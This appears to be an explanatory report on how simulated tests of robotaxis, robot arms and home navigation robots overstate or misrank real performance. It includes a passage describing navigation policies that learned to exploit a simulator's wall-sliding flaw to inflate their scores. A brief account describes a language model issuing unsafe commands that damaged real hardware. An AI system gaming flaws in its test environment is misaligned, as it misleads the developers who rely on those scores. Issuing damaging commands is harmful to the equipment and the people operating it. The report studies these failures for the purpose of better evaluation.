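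Waymo's cars can request advice from remote workers when the software is uncertain about a scene. On 12 January that advice determined what the car did, so the worker was part of the driving system. A test of the driving software alone leaves the worker out. A simulation needs a substitute for the worker, and the simplest is a rule that always gives the correct answer. With that rule, the car in this scene stops, sends its question, receives the answer "Yes" and waits. The simulator records a pass every time, and that result would be wrong even if the streets, lights and traffic were simulated perfectly.

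Suppose Waymo's cars meet 1,000 stopped buses, handle 950 correctly without help and ask a worker about the other 50. If the workers get one answer in 25 wrong, the cars will illegally pass two buses. A test with a simulated worker who always answers correctly would find neither error. A tester could program the simulated worker to make mistakes, but would have to know how often real workers make them, which depends on the video they see, the wording of the question, the time they have and how many other cars need an answer. Traffic passing a bus might also make a worker more likely to believe that its signals are off. The NTSB has not said why this worker answered "No", and its investigation was still open when it published the account.

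Waymo could measure the error rate fairly cheaply by slipping recorded scenes with known answers into the workers' normal shifts. This would be a physical trial of the human part of the system, and it would need no bus or car. Waymo would have to repeat it when the software changes, because a new release may send workers different questions, or questions about harder scenes.

The question might be unnecessary if the cars treated every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its lights show, as Koopman suggests. A car would then sometimes wait behind an empty parked bus, delaying its passengers and the traffic behind, but a mistaken "No" could not send it past children. NHTSA had already asked Waymo on 3 December what part remote workers play and how they or the software decide that a car may proceed. Its letter defined the system under investigation to include equipment and data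 "on or off the vehicle".

The 12 January incident also shows how violations could continue even if the update worked as Waymo had promised. The recalled fault made a car drive on because it seemed to be in the way. On 12 January the car drove on because of a wrong answer, so fixing the recalled fault would not have prevented the incident.

### Whether the fix worked

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a recall solved the problem. Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) that the agency found most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update in November 2025. The agency will look for the causes of these later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026)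 adds that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential. It also notes that a query is not a finding that the fix failed, though it can lead to a demand for another recall.

Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behavior around school buses and had "received no citations since March". It had earlier said that the November update made its cars better than human drivers there, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

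NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents came after the update shows that the update did not end the problem. The update could still have greatly reduced the weekly rate of incidents, because the period after it was much longer than the period before it. The faulty release dates from 20 August 2025, about 13 weeks before the update was complete. From then until the query opened there were about 35 school weeks, allowing 15 weeks for holidays. If the update had halved the weekly rate, about 57% of the incidents would still have come after it.

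Waymo's statement weakens this defense. If there were no citations after March, and citations are a fair guide to incidents, then nearly all the incidents after the update happened in the 12 or so school weeks between it and the beginning of March, a period about as long as the one before the update. If most of the incidents happened in those weeks, the November update achieved little, and a later change or something else ended the violations.

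In Austin, by contrast, the school district had counted 19 violations by 20 November and 24 by mid-January, so most of those 24 came before the update or during its rollout. NHTSA must have counted many incidents that happened later or elsewhere, or that never led to a ticket. Unticketed incidents are quite possible, since the first case Waymo knew about, on 22 September, came from its own monitoring and did not result in a citation. The five extra Austin violations are weak evidence for or against the update. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, six school weeks would have produced nine on average, and five or fewer would have occurred by chance about one time in nine.

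Months without any citation are better evidence. At the old Austin rate, even four school weeks without a violation would happen by chance only about once in 400 tries. This assumes that Waymo's cars met as many buses as before and that the cameras and ticketing worked the same way. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has published figures that would confirm this. The cars might, for instance, be meeting fewer buses because Waymo routes them around school stops. That would be a sensible precaution, which Koopman recommends, but the lack of citations would then not show that the software had become better at waiting for stopped buses.

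The comparison with human drivers has the same weakness. Austin issued more than 7,000 citations to drivers of all kinds, compared with 24 for Waymo. Koopman divides these by the number of cars, which gives a rate of 12% for Waymo's 200 cars in Austin and about 1% for the area's other cars. But a robotaxi spends far more of the day on the road. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and an estimated 2,000 vehicles work out at about 1,000 miles a week per robotaxi, while an ordinary American car covers little more than 200. Per mile, Waymo's rate was therefore perhaps two or three times the human rate, rather than twelve times. This estimate is rough, since many of a robotaxi's miles fall in the evening or at weekends, when there are no school buses to pass. Testing Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers would require the share of stopped buses that each group passes illegally.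 The company's Safety Board reviewed rates for human drivers before deciding on the recall, but the recall report does not include them.

The absence of collisions in the school bus incidents is also only limited reassurance. Waymo argued in the recall report that its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a stopped bus, but this safeguard has limits. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, despite braking hard. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026) that the car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Braking made the collision milder but did not prevent it. The law requires cars to stop for a school bus before any child steps out because braking after a child appears may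 not prevent a collision.

In a letter of 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked for the number of times each Waymo vehicle had met a stopped school bus. With that number for each software release and a count of illegal passes that includes those approved by remote workers, the agency could work out whether the November update reduced the failure rate and whether a later release did better.

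## The same robot arms in simulation and on hardware

Robot arms are easier to study than robotaxis on public streets because a researcher can lay out the same objects on a simulated table and a real one, run the same policy on both and count every outcome. Several teams did this in 2026, and their results help show when a simulator ranks robots correctly, how much it overstates their success, and which errors in the simulated physics matter.

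### Forty-five layouts on two tables

The SO-101 is a small open-source robot arm with 3D-printed parts that cost about $120 to $150. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) built a digital twin of one arm and its surroundings and tested robots on five kinds of instruction: put one object in a plastic bin, put four objects in it, put an object next to another, put it between two others, or move it in a given direction. Hickok then repeated 45 simulated layouts, nine for each kind of instruction, on a real table, lining up the real objects with outlines of the simulated ones projected onto the view from an overhead camera.

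Four of the five systems were learned policies that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into arm movements. For these tasks, they were trained only on demonstrations recorded in the digital twin. The fifth was an AI agent, a language model that acts over many steps with tools. In this agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol writes short programs to find, carry and place objects, and uses one of the four policies, Galaxea 0.5, to grasp them.

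| System | Successes in simulation (of 45) | Successes on the real arm (of 45) | Overstatement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 | 29 | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 | 24 | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 | 11 | 31 |
| π0.5 | 22 | 8 | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 | 7 | 9 |

The simulator ranked the five systems in the same order as the real arm, a rank correlation of 1. The exact match was probably partly luck, since π0.5 and MolmoAct2 finished only one success apart on the real arm. The agent's lead over Galaxea 0.5 is also less certain than the simulation suggested. In simulation, the agent solved ten layouts that Galaxea 0.5 failed and failed two that Galaxea 0.5 solved. On the real arm the split was ten to five, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 30% of the time if the two were equally good.

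The simulated scores were 9 to 31 points higher than the real ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from each would not have given the real scores. Statistical methods can combine many simulated attempts with a few physical ones, but each system would need its own physical attempts.

The five systems made 225 pairs of attempts. Both attempts succeeded in 69 pairs and both failed in 89. Another 57 pairs succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the real arm. So 45% of the 126 simulated successes failed on the real arm, and the simulator missed 39% of the 146 physical failures. Even a perfect simulator would sometimes disagree with the real arm, because the systems do not act identically each time, but it would do so about equally often in both directions. Chance might therefore account for about ten of the missed failures, and the remaining 40 or more probably come from the simulator.

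Hickok traces many of these failures to the bin. An attempt fails if the bin moves more than half an inch, and the real bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so a brush from the gripper that left the simulated bin in place pushed the real one away. GR00T N1.7 put a single object into the bin in all nine simulated attempts and in three of the nine real ones. The agent knocked the real bin in five of its 16 failures. Weighing the real bin and correcting the weight in the simulator would probably have been enough to catch these failures. Rerunning the simulated layouts with a lighter bin would show how much of the gap between simulation and hardware the weight explains.

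### Three simulators and five policies

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, tests whether the simulator rankings that developers use to choose between policies hold outside the set-ups on which the simulators' makers checked them. It covers five policies, nine tabletop tasks and three existing simulated benchmarks, SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM. The team ran 11,800 simulated rollouts and 1,115 real ones. In each setting, it disturbed the tasks in up to four ways: changing the lighting or blurring the images, moving the objects, rewording the instructions, and swapping in objects that the policies had not seen.

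Rank correlation treats every swap in a ranking alike, although swapping two nearly equal policies does little harm. Wang and colleagues therefore also report the mean maximum rank violation, a measure introduced with SIMPLER. Call the real success rates of two policies *R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ. If the simulator orders the two policies wrongly, their rank violation is |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ|, the real difference between them. If it orders them correctly, the violation is zero. For each of the *N* policies, take its largest violation against any other policy, then average:

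MMRV = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(*i*, *j*)

Three imaginary policies and two imaginary simulators show the difference:

| Policy | Real success | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Q | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| R | 20% | 40% | 60% |

Simulator X swaps the order of P and Q, which are 10 points apart in reality. The largest violations are 0.1 for P, 0.1 for Q and 0 for R, so the mean maximum rank violation is 0.067. Simulator Y swaps Q and R, which are 30 points apart, so its mean is (0 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 = 0.2. Both simulators have a rank correlation of 0.5, but a developer who trusted Y could pick R over the much better Q. Neither measure shows whether a simulator overstates scores.

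The table below gives both measures, averaged over the disturbances, for the three real simulators. The last four columns show which disturbances hurt the policies most. The results are scaled linearly for each policy, from 0 for the disturbance under which it did best to 1 for the one under which it did worst, and then averaged over the five policies.

| | Rank correlation | Mean maximum rank violation | Changed images | Moved objects | Reworded instructions | New objects |
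|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm | | | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.030 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.060 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.128 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | not tested |

On the real arm, new objects reduced the policies' performance the most, and changed images barely reduced it. REALM reproduced that order. In VLA-Arena, moved objects reduced performance the most and new objects reduced it much less, so a developer who relied on it would have worked on the wrong weakness. The averages also hide large differences between types of change. Under reworded instructions, VLA-Arena ranked the policies in the same order as the real arm. Under changed images, its ranking had zero correlation with the real one and placed GR00T N1.7 fourth of five, although that policy came first on the real arm.

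The SIMPLER paper reported a strong correlation between simulated and real results for the policies and tasks it studied. The weak correlation here suggests, as Hickok concludes, that such a check may hold only for the set-up it was made on. The real ranking is also uncertain, because each policy had about 45 real attempts per disturbance. Two policies that each succeed half the time could easily finish ten percentage points apart by chance, so even a perfect simulator would not always have reached a correlation of 1.

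The team improved REALM's predictions by giving the policies a little extra training on demonstrations from the simulator, so that its unfamiliar look mattered less. This raised the average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the policies responded to disturbances less realistically than with no extra training, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the policies fitting the simulated tasks too closely.

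Simulated tests can also hide failures when the physics is right, if every attempt starts from nearly the same position. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, examined ten simulated tasks from the widely used benchmark LIBERO. In six of them, the object to be picked up is in the same place in all 50 standard starts. Two policies, X-VLA and π0.5, both succeeded on about 98% of the standard starts. The researchers then moved the objects by 4 to 12 centimetres and kept only the new positions where another policy usually succeeded. X-VLA succeeded on 22% of these and π0.5 on 89%. The experiment was entirely simulated, so better-chosen simulated tests were enough to reveal the difference. A real trial would probably show some of it without planning, because people do not put a soup can back in exactly the same place each time.

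### How wrong physics becomes a failed grasp

Four properties of an object largely decide whether a gripper can pick it up, and a simulator can have any of them wrong.

*Friction* limits how much weight the fingers can hold. Two fingers that each press with force *F* can support a weight of up to 2*μF*, where *μ* is the friction coefficient. If each finger presses with 5 newtons and the simulated coefficient is 0.5, they can hold about 500 grams. If the real object is slippery, with a coefficient of 0.2, they can hold only about 200 grams. A 300-gram jar would then rise in simulation but slide out of the real gripper.

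*Mass* appears in the same calculation and also determines how far an object moves when something bumps it, as with Hickok's bin. If the simulated object is too light, the gripper can lift it too easily, and if it is too heavy, it can stay in place when the real one would slide or tip over.

An object's size determines how accurately the robot must aim. Hickok scaled down many of the larger simulated objects to between 0.7 and 0.9 times their real size. If a gripper opens 70 millimetres and the real object is 65 millimetres wide, there are 2.5 millimetres to spare on each side. A simulated copy at 0.8 times the size is 52 millimetres wide, which leaves 9 millimetres on each side. A policy that aims 5 millimetres off will grasp the simulated object but hit the real one.

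*Shape* matters because a physics engine, the part of a simulator that calculates motion and contact, usually replaces the detailed surface visible on the screen with simpler solid pieces that have no hollows, which are faster to check for contact. If the pieces are too coarse, they fill in the inside of a bowl. A gripper that can lift a wide bowl only by pinching its wall will then fail, and an object placed in the bowl will rest on an invisible surface level with the rim. These failures would not happen physically. Filling in the bowl can also make it too heavy. A light plastic bowl 15 centimetres across, treated as a solid half-sphere with the density of water, weighs nearly 900 grams.

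Verma, Cilio and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation*, tested how much such details matter by simulating the same two-armed robot and its workplace twice. For the first version, they measured each object's size against a printed board of known dimensions, estimated its mass and friction, and used collision shapes that kept bowls and mugs hollow. For the second, they followed a common open-source recipe. They judged sizes by eye from a photograph, used collision shapes that filled in the bowls and mugs, and kept the engine's default values, including a friction coefficient of 0.5 and the density of water for every object.

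Two policies ran five tasks 20 times in each simulated version and 20 times on the real robot. The average simulated score was off by 7 points in the careful version and by 17.5 points in the standard one. The Pearson correlation with the real scores was 0.90 for the careful version and 0.51 for the standard one, but with only ten pairs of policy and task, that gap could be due to chance. The researchers changed everything at once, including the background images, so the results do not show whether size, mass, friction or shape made the difference. They work for Kaedim, which builds such simulated objects and paid for the real trials, although an outside evaluator ran and graded them.

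### The can that flew out of the basket

The physics engine can also contain errors. One task in RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, is to put a can in a basket. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, noticed attempts in which the robot placed the can correctly but it then shot out of the basket. In one case the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second within 4 milliseconds, while the robot was not touching it. The benchmark recorded this as a policy failure.

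The researchers wrote software that records every physical step of an attempt and replays it, either exactly or with one setting changed. They traced the problem to the way the physics engine, PhysX, measures the distance between two solid pieces. The calculation uses a series of triangles and discards any below a size limit as too small to be reliable. In RoboTwin's version of PhysX this limit is fixed, and a right-angled triangle whose two shorter sides are 1.8 centimetres already falls below it. Triangles this small are common in the thin wall of a basket. When the engine discards one, the calculation can stop early and produce the wrong closest points. In the attempts they traced, the engine typically calculated that the can and the wall overlapped by about 2 centimetres when they were 1.5 centimetres apart. It then removed the whole overlap in one 4-millisecond step, which requires a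 speed of about 5 metres per second, so the can flew out.

The problem occurred mostly in five tasks with thin-walled containers. In the first audit, a policy called LingBot-VA failed these tasks 44 times, and 40 of those attempts contained a false contact or similar unexplained jump. RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations, which have access to the exact position of every object, failed in the same way. After the team lowered the limit to the value that later versions of PhysX use, LingBot-VA's successes rose from 89 to 98 out of 100. Its success rate on 39 other tasks stayed the same.

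The repair also changed the ranking of five models:

| Model | Original engine (of 100) | Repaired engine (of 100) | Real robot (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 89 | 98 | 24 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 86 | 98 | 23 |
| LingBot-VLA | 82 | 95 | 21 |
| HyVLA | 90 | 94 | 20 |
| StarVLA | 60 | 71 | 10 |

HyVLA ranked first in the original engine but fourth on the real robot. After the repair, the rank correlation with the real results rose from 0.40 to 0.97, and the mean maximum rank violation, calculated with the formula above, fell from 0.08 to less than 0.01.

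These figures overstate how decisive the repair was. Four of the five models finished within four successes of one another on the real robot, out of 30 attempts each. The real trials also used three tasks instead of the five simulated ones, and the team trained each model separately for the real robot, so the trials were not strictly paired. Zhou and colleagues later ran HyVLA another 200 times in the repaired engine, and it succeeded 196 times. Adding those attempts moves it above LingBot-VLA and lowers the rank correlation to about 0.87. The ranking still improved, but 150 real attempts are too few to show by how much.

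The same audit covered RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark, whose organizers also publish real results. Removing the faulty attempts did not change the ranking of eight models, and the rank correlation with real success stayed at 0.81. The RoboDojo results also contradict Hickok's suggestion that simulated success rates be read as an upper limit. X-VLA succeeded in 15.8% of simulated attempts and 3.3% of real ones, but OpenWAM succeeded in 19.4% of simulated attempts and 24.4% of real ones. An engine that throws out correctly placed objects causes false alarms, and a bin that is too heavy causes missed failures. One simulator can have both kinds of error, so its score may be too high or too low.

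### A clock that stops while the model thinks

Many simulators pause the clock while the controller decides what to do, which matters most when a language model controls the arm. A learned policy produces movements almost continuously, but a large language model may need several seconds to decide on the next one. *HexaShell* (2026) describes a set-up with a paused clock in which "perception and reasoning are free" and only the robot's movements count toward the step limit.

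Hickok's test followed the same rule on the real table. The arm held still while the agent's language model was working, and the time limit counted only movement. The limit was 30 seconds for most tasks and 75 for filling the bin with four objects. In total elapsed time, the median attempt took 197 seconds for the agent and 38 seconds for Galaxea 0.5 alone. In one successful attempt, the agent took 9.2 minutes to place a pair of tongs between a razor and a toy fire truck. If the limit had included thinking time, at least half of the agent's attempts would have exceeded it.

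Simulated tests with a limit on total time show the same weakness. *RoboThink* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on simulated arms whose movements drifted slightly from their commands. Acting alone, Astra solved 1% of the tasks within one minute, 37% within two and 81% within five. Opus solved 0% within one minute and 22% within two. When a learned policy moved the arm and the language model only advised it, the system solved 53% within one minute.

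Pausing a simulation while the robot reasons hides the delay, but probably changes few outcomes when objects stay where they are, since a bowl on a table will be in the same place three minutes later. Pausing matters far more when other things are moving. RT-Safe is a simulated test in which agents travel among pedestrians and vehicles. According to figures in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), agents completed 91% of tasks when the world paused during their reasoning and 94% when it kept running, but they collided 12 times as often in the running version. The share of tasks completed without any safety incident fell from 19.8% to 0.7%, a problem that a test scoring only completion would have missed. The two versions also gave the agents different instructions about timing, as *RT-Safe* (2026) acknowledges, so the pause may not explain the whole difference.

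A simulator could catch these failures if the simulated world kept moving while the model computes. *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes an agent whose simulated clock includes the planning delay, while the arm continues with its previous instructions. The tester still has to choose a realistic delay, which depends on the model, the network and how busy the provider's computers are, whereas a test on a real robot includes the actual delay.

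### GPT-6 Astra and other language models on real arms

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (October 2026) compared Astra's performance in simulation and on real robots. In simulation, Astra could study successful demonstrations first and had up to ten times the usual number of movement steps. It succeeded in 81.9% of RoboDojo's tasks, about three times its rate with the normal number of steps. Attempts with the extra steps took more than three hours on average.

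The researchers then ran Astra on eight real robot set-ups, including single arms, a pair of arms, wheeled robots and a humanoid. It received no demonstrations, normally had 60 minutes per attempt, and worked beside an operator with an emergency stop. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts. It folded cloth with one of the arms in 2 of 4 attempts and completed navigation and search tasks on a wheeled robot in 9 of 23. It failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug, which were spread over three set-ups.

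The tasks and conditions differed from those in simulation, so these numbers do not measure a sim-to-real gap directly. But they suggest that simulated scores are least reliable for tasks that require precision. In RoboDojo, those tasks gained most from the extra steps, because the model could miss, look again and adjust. A real arm that presses a plug against the wrong part of a socket is subject to safety and mechanical limits, so it cannot retry as freely as a simulated arm. Even simulated robots could not always recover. In one attempt, the robot tipped over a cup, righted it and went on pouring, but the spilled liquid remained on the table.

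Physical trials also showed that the result depends on where the cameras are. With one arm, Astra failed to put a flower in a vase because its only close-up camera was on the wrist that held the flower and could not see the opening. With two arms, it moved the free arm until that arm's camera could see the vase, then completed the task. A simulator that models the camera positions exactly could reproduce this, if engineers thought to include the task.

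*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on one real two-armed robot. The models chose target positions for the grippers, and ordinary control software moved the arms. Each model attempted six RoboDojo tasks 20 times per configuration, with at most 40 moves per attempt, and earned partial credit for each stage it completed. The best models averaged between 45% and 48%, mostly from partial credit, and rarely finished a task.

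A robot policy can rank first in simulation and still be unsafe on hardware. In an earlier experiment by another team, Astra outperformed all 40 published robot policies on RoboDojo in simulation, according to Leet and colleagues. That team stopped its trials on real arms after 33 recorded attempts because the model repeatedly gave unsafe commands that damaged the hardware. In their own experiment, Leet and colleagues used software guards that limited how far an arm could move at once and kept it within its operating range.

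Many of the failures came from physical details. The arms sagged slightly, so a gripper could end up below its target, and objects seen at an angle appeared to be somewhere else. The two models that were weakest at grasping closed the gripper on nothing in 64% and 59% of their attempts, compared with 32% to 39% for Astra, Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The bowls had such thin walls that the gripper gave the same reading whether it held a bowl or nothing. The stronger models checked by trying to lift the bowl, while the weaker ones often let go of a bowl they were holding. A simulator that reports contact directly to the model would not have tested whether it could work out if it was holding something.

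The stronger models mostly failed by making mistakes they could not undo, such as knocking an object off the table or squeezing a pen lid so that it shot out of reach. In one task, the team had placed two bottles so far from the robot that its arms were almost fully stretched when they reached them, and only 6 of 180 attempts stood even one bottle upright. Physical tests can therefore understate what a system can do when they are poorly set up.

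Leet and colleagues estimate that the best score doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026. That pace cannot continue for long on this test, because a score of 48% can double only once before it reaches the maximum. Still, the trend is a good reason not to treat any of these failures as permanent. The scores are also less certain than they would be if humans had graded the attempts, because GPT-6 Astra graded the videos of every attempt, including its own.

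Automatic graders of robot videos often make mistakes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of 13 such graders, the best of which reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a grader recognizes, so guessing gives 0.5. A newer model such as Astra may do better, and comparing its grades with people's on a sample of videos would show how much.

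Cost is another obstacle that success rates don't measure. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the model used 1.13 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in 50 simulated RoboDojo attempts that it controlled directly, more than 22 million per attempt. Working with a learned policy reduced the total to 625 million. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), which compares four leading models, also names cost and response delay as the main barriers to practical use.

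### Video models as simulators

Some researchers replace the physics engine with a video model, a neural network trained on recordings to predict how scenes change. The model receives a camera image and the robot's next movements and generates the images that should follow. The policy computes its next movements from these images as it would from real camera images, and the process repeats until the attempt ends. A person or another model then labels the video as a success or failure.

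This method avoids several of the errors described above, because nobody has to enter the mass of a bin, choose a friction coefficient or build a collision shape for a bowl. But the model still has to predict the effects of these properties correctly, and it has no mass setting that someone could correct by weighing the bin. It may also generate a plausible grasp where the real fingers would have slipped, especially if it has learned mainly from recordings of successful attempts.

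Hickok notes that publicly released video models often predict success for attempts that are known to have failed, but gives no rate. The automatic grader can miss more failures by misjudging the generated video. Before relying on a video model, a team can measure how often it wrongly predicts success. The team can collect recordings of failed attempts, give the model the first image and the robot's actual movements from each, and count how many of the generated videos end in success. The recordings have to come from a physical robot, and the team should not have used them to train the model.

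## Robots finding their way through real homes

A home robot has to navigate rooms it has never seen, and each wrong move changes what its camera sees next. Two older experiments compared navigation in simulation and in physical rooms. The robots are out of date, but both teams traced the failures to specific features of the simulator, which is hard to do from the success rates that companies publish today.

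### Sliding along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested nine navigation policies on LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, in a 6.5 by 10 metre room with cardboard obstacles. They also tested the policies in a virtual copy of the room, which they scanned with a 3D camera and ran in Habitat, a simulator that several of them had helped to build and that was the basis of a public competition that year. In each attempt the robot received the position of a goal and had to stop within 20 centimetres of it. It could only move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees or stop. Each policy made 45 attempts in the real room and 45 in the virtual one. The physical attempts took 40.5 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

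With the competition's settings, nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, so the simulated success rates could not show which policy was best. Success rates in the real room varied widely, and their Pearson correlation with the simulated rates was 0.18. The team also used a stricter score, which is zero for a failed attempt and otherwise the length of the shortest possible route divided by the length of the robot's route. On that score the correlation was 0.60, and the simulator put 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

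Much of the problem came from how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit an obstacle slid along it, as characters do in many video games, where sliding makes movement smooth for human players. The real LoCoBot has bump sensors and stops on contact.

The policies learned by trial and error over 500 million simulated steps, so they could come to exploit this flaw. Suppose a wall runs at 30 degrees to the robot's heading. A robot that uses one command to turn along the wall and then moves 25 centimetres with each of the next three covers 75 centimetres in four commands. In the simulator, a robot that keeps pushing forward slides about 22 centimetres with each command and covers 87. Pushing stays ahead for the first seven commands, so training can reinforce it, even though the pushing robot would not move in a real room.

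Habitat's scoring further rewarded the shortcut. It measured each slide as a straight line between its start and end points, so when a robot slid around the corner of an obstacle, the measured route cut through the obstacle. As a result, some routes were scored as shorter than the shortest possible route.

Kadian and colleagues switched sliding off in the simulator and retested the same nine policies without retraining them. The correlation for success rose from 0.18 to 0.844, and the correlation for the route score rose from 0.60 to 0.875. The number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from nine to five.

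The published scores suggest that the policies' learned behavior was only part of the problem. Six of the nine had trained with sliding off, so they could not have learned to exploit it. Their average route score was still 0.08 higher in the sliding simulator than in the real room, probably because sliding along walls helps any robot that steers badly. For the three trained with sliding on, the gap was 0.16. The paper warns that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" on real robots, but these three averaged 0.61 in the real room, against 0.55 for the other six. The six had also trained with random errors added to their movements, so sliding was not the only difference between the groups. Still, sliding seems to have distorted the simulator scores more than it harmed the robots' real performance.

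The improved correlation of 0.84 is probably higher than it would be elsewhere, because the team tried 22 combinations of settings and kept the one that best matched these nine policies in this one room. With only nine policies, it is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97. But real walls do stop robots, so there was a good reason to switch sliding off regardless of the correlation. *Out of the Box* (2021), by another team, also describes LoCoBots getting stuck in real rooms as they tried to slide along the walls. Changing one simulator setting would have exposed this failure, but physical trials were needed to show that the setting mattered.

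### Three ways to find a couch

The task is harder when the robot does not know where its goal is. Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, told a wheeled robot called Stretch to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed in six homes it had never seen. It had to stop within a metre of the object, in at most 200 steps and with no more than 20 collisions. The team compared three methods:

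- The *classical* method builds a floor plan as the robot moves, marks the objects it recognizes, and heads for the nearest unexplored area until the target appears.
- The *modular* method uses the same floor plan and object recognition, but a learned policy chooses where to explore next, based on where such objects usually are.
- The *end-to-end* method is a single neural network that turns camera and depth images directly into movements. It learned in simulation from 80,000 human demonstrations.

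| Method | Success in simulation (1,093 attempts in 20 scanned homes) | Success in six real homes (60 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

In simulation the three methods were within four points of each other, so a developer could reasonably have chosen the end-to-end network because it needs no hand-built map. The trials in real homes ruled out that network but gave weaker evidence for choosing between the other two methods. The modular method succeeded in eight attempts where the classical one failed, and failed in two where the classical one succeeded. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 11% of the time.

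The fall from 77% to 23% combines the results of two different networks. Before visiting all six homes, the team trained four versions of the end-to-end method and tried each ten times in one home:

| Version | Trained with the robot's own camera settings | Object recognition learned from | Extra trial-and-error training | Success in simulation | Successes in a real home (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
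| 1 | no | simulated images | yes | 77% | 0 |
| 2 | yes | simulated images | yes | 71% | 0 |
| 3 | yes | real photographs | yes | 61% | 1 |
| 4 | yes | real photographs | no | 48% | 3 |

The 77% is version 1's score in simulation, and the 23% is the real-world score of version 4, which the team took to the six homes. Version 4 had scored 48% in simulation. Version 1, which would have won a competition held in simulation, had no successes in ten real attempts. Ten attempts are too few to be sure how the versions rank in reality. But every change that lowered the simulated score either helped in the real home or made no difference there, and a developer guided by the simulator would have rejected all of them.

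### Why camera images broke one design

In the classical and modular methods, the camera image goes only to the object recognition software, which was trained on real photographs. Its results become labels on a floor plan divided into 5-centimetre squares, and the policy that decides where to explore uses only that plan. A floor plan of a simulated home looks much like one of a real home, so a policy trained on simulated plans also works in real homes.

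The end-to-end network works directly on images, and simulated images differ from real ones in texture, light and detail. Gervet and colleagues measured the effect on object recognition alone, using a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1. Software trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones. Software trained on real photographs scored 0.50 on real images and 0.35 on simulated ones. Engineers can replace the recognition software in the modular method without changing anything else, but in the end-to-end method they have to retrain the whole network, because the rest of it was trained on the old software's output.

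Errors also build up over an attempt. A network that misjudged one image in a hundred would have a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake, and a wrong turn can lead to a view unlike anything in its training. The end-to-end robot exceeded the collision limit in 18 of its 46 failures in the six homes. In other failures, it saw the object but drove past, or kept returning to the same rooms.

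### Failures that occurred in only one setting

The modular method scored 81% in simulation and 90% in real homes, but the causes of its failures suggest that the simulator is less accurate than those scores imply.

| Cause of failure (modular method) | In simulation (203 failures) | In real homes (6 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Object recognition error | 110 | 0 |
| Stuck in a narrow passage | 60 | 0 |
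| Did not find the object in time | 33 | 1 |
| Depth sensor error | not simulated | 5 |

Most of the simulated failures came from flaws in the 3D scans of the homes. A badly scanned couch could be unrecognizable, and errors in the scanned floor left passages too narrow for the robot to plan a route through. Real couches and doorways don't have these defects, so these failures were false alarms.

The simulator missed failures caused by depth sensor errors because it assumed perfect depth readings. When the robot approached a door at an angle, noise in the readings could fill in the opening, so the floor plan showed a wall. A mirror caused a second bed to appear on the plan, behind the wall. A television screen was so reflective that the sensor measured a distance beyond its range, and the television never appeared on the plan. The small car's simulated depth sensor, described earlier, was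 also too clean to reveal its failures.

An engineer who used the simulator to decide what to fix would have started with object recognition, which caused none of the modular robot's six real failures. The same recognition software did cause 3 of the classical method's 12 failures in the same homes.

The simulation also scored some successes as failures. Only 733 of the modular method's 1,093 attempts (67%) were originally scored as successes. In another 157, the robot had reached an object of the right kind that nobody had labelled. The researchers counted these as successes too, which raised the rate to 81%.

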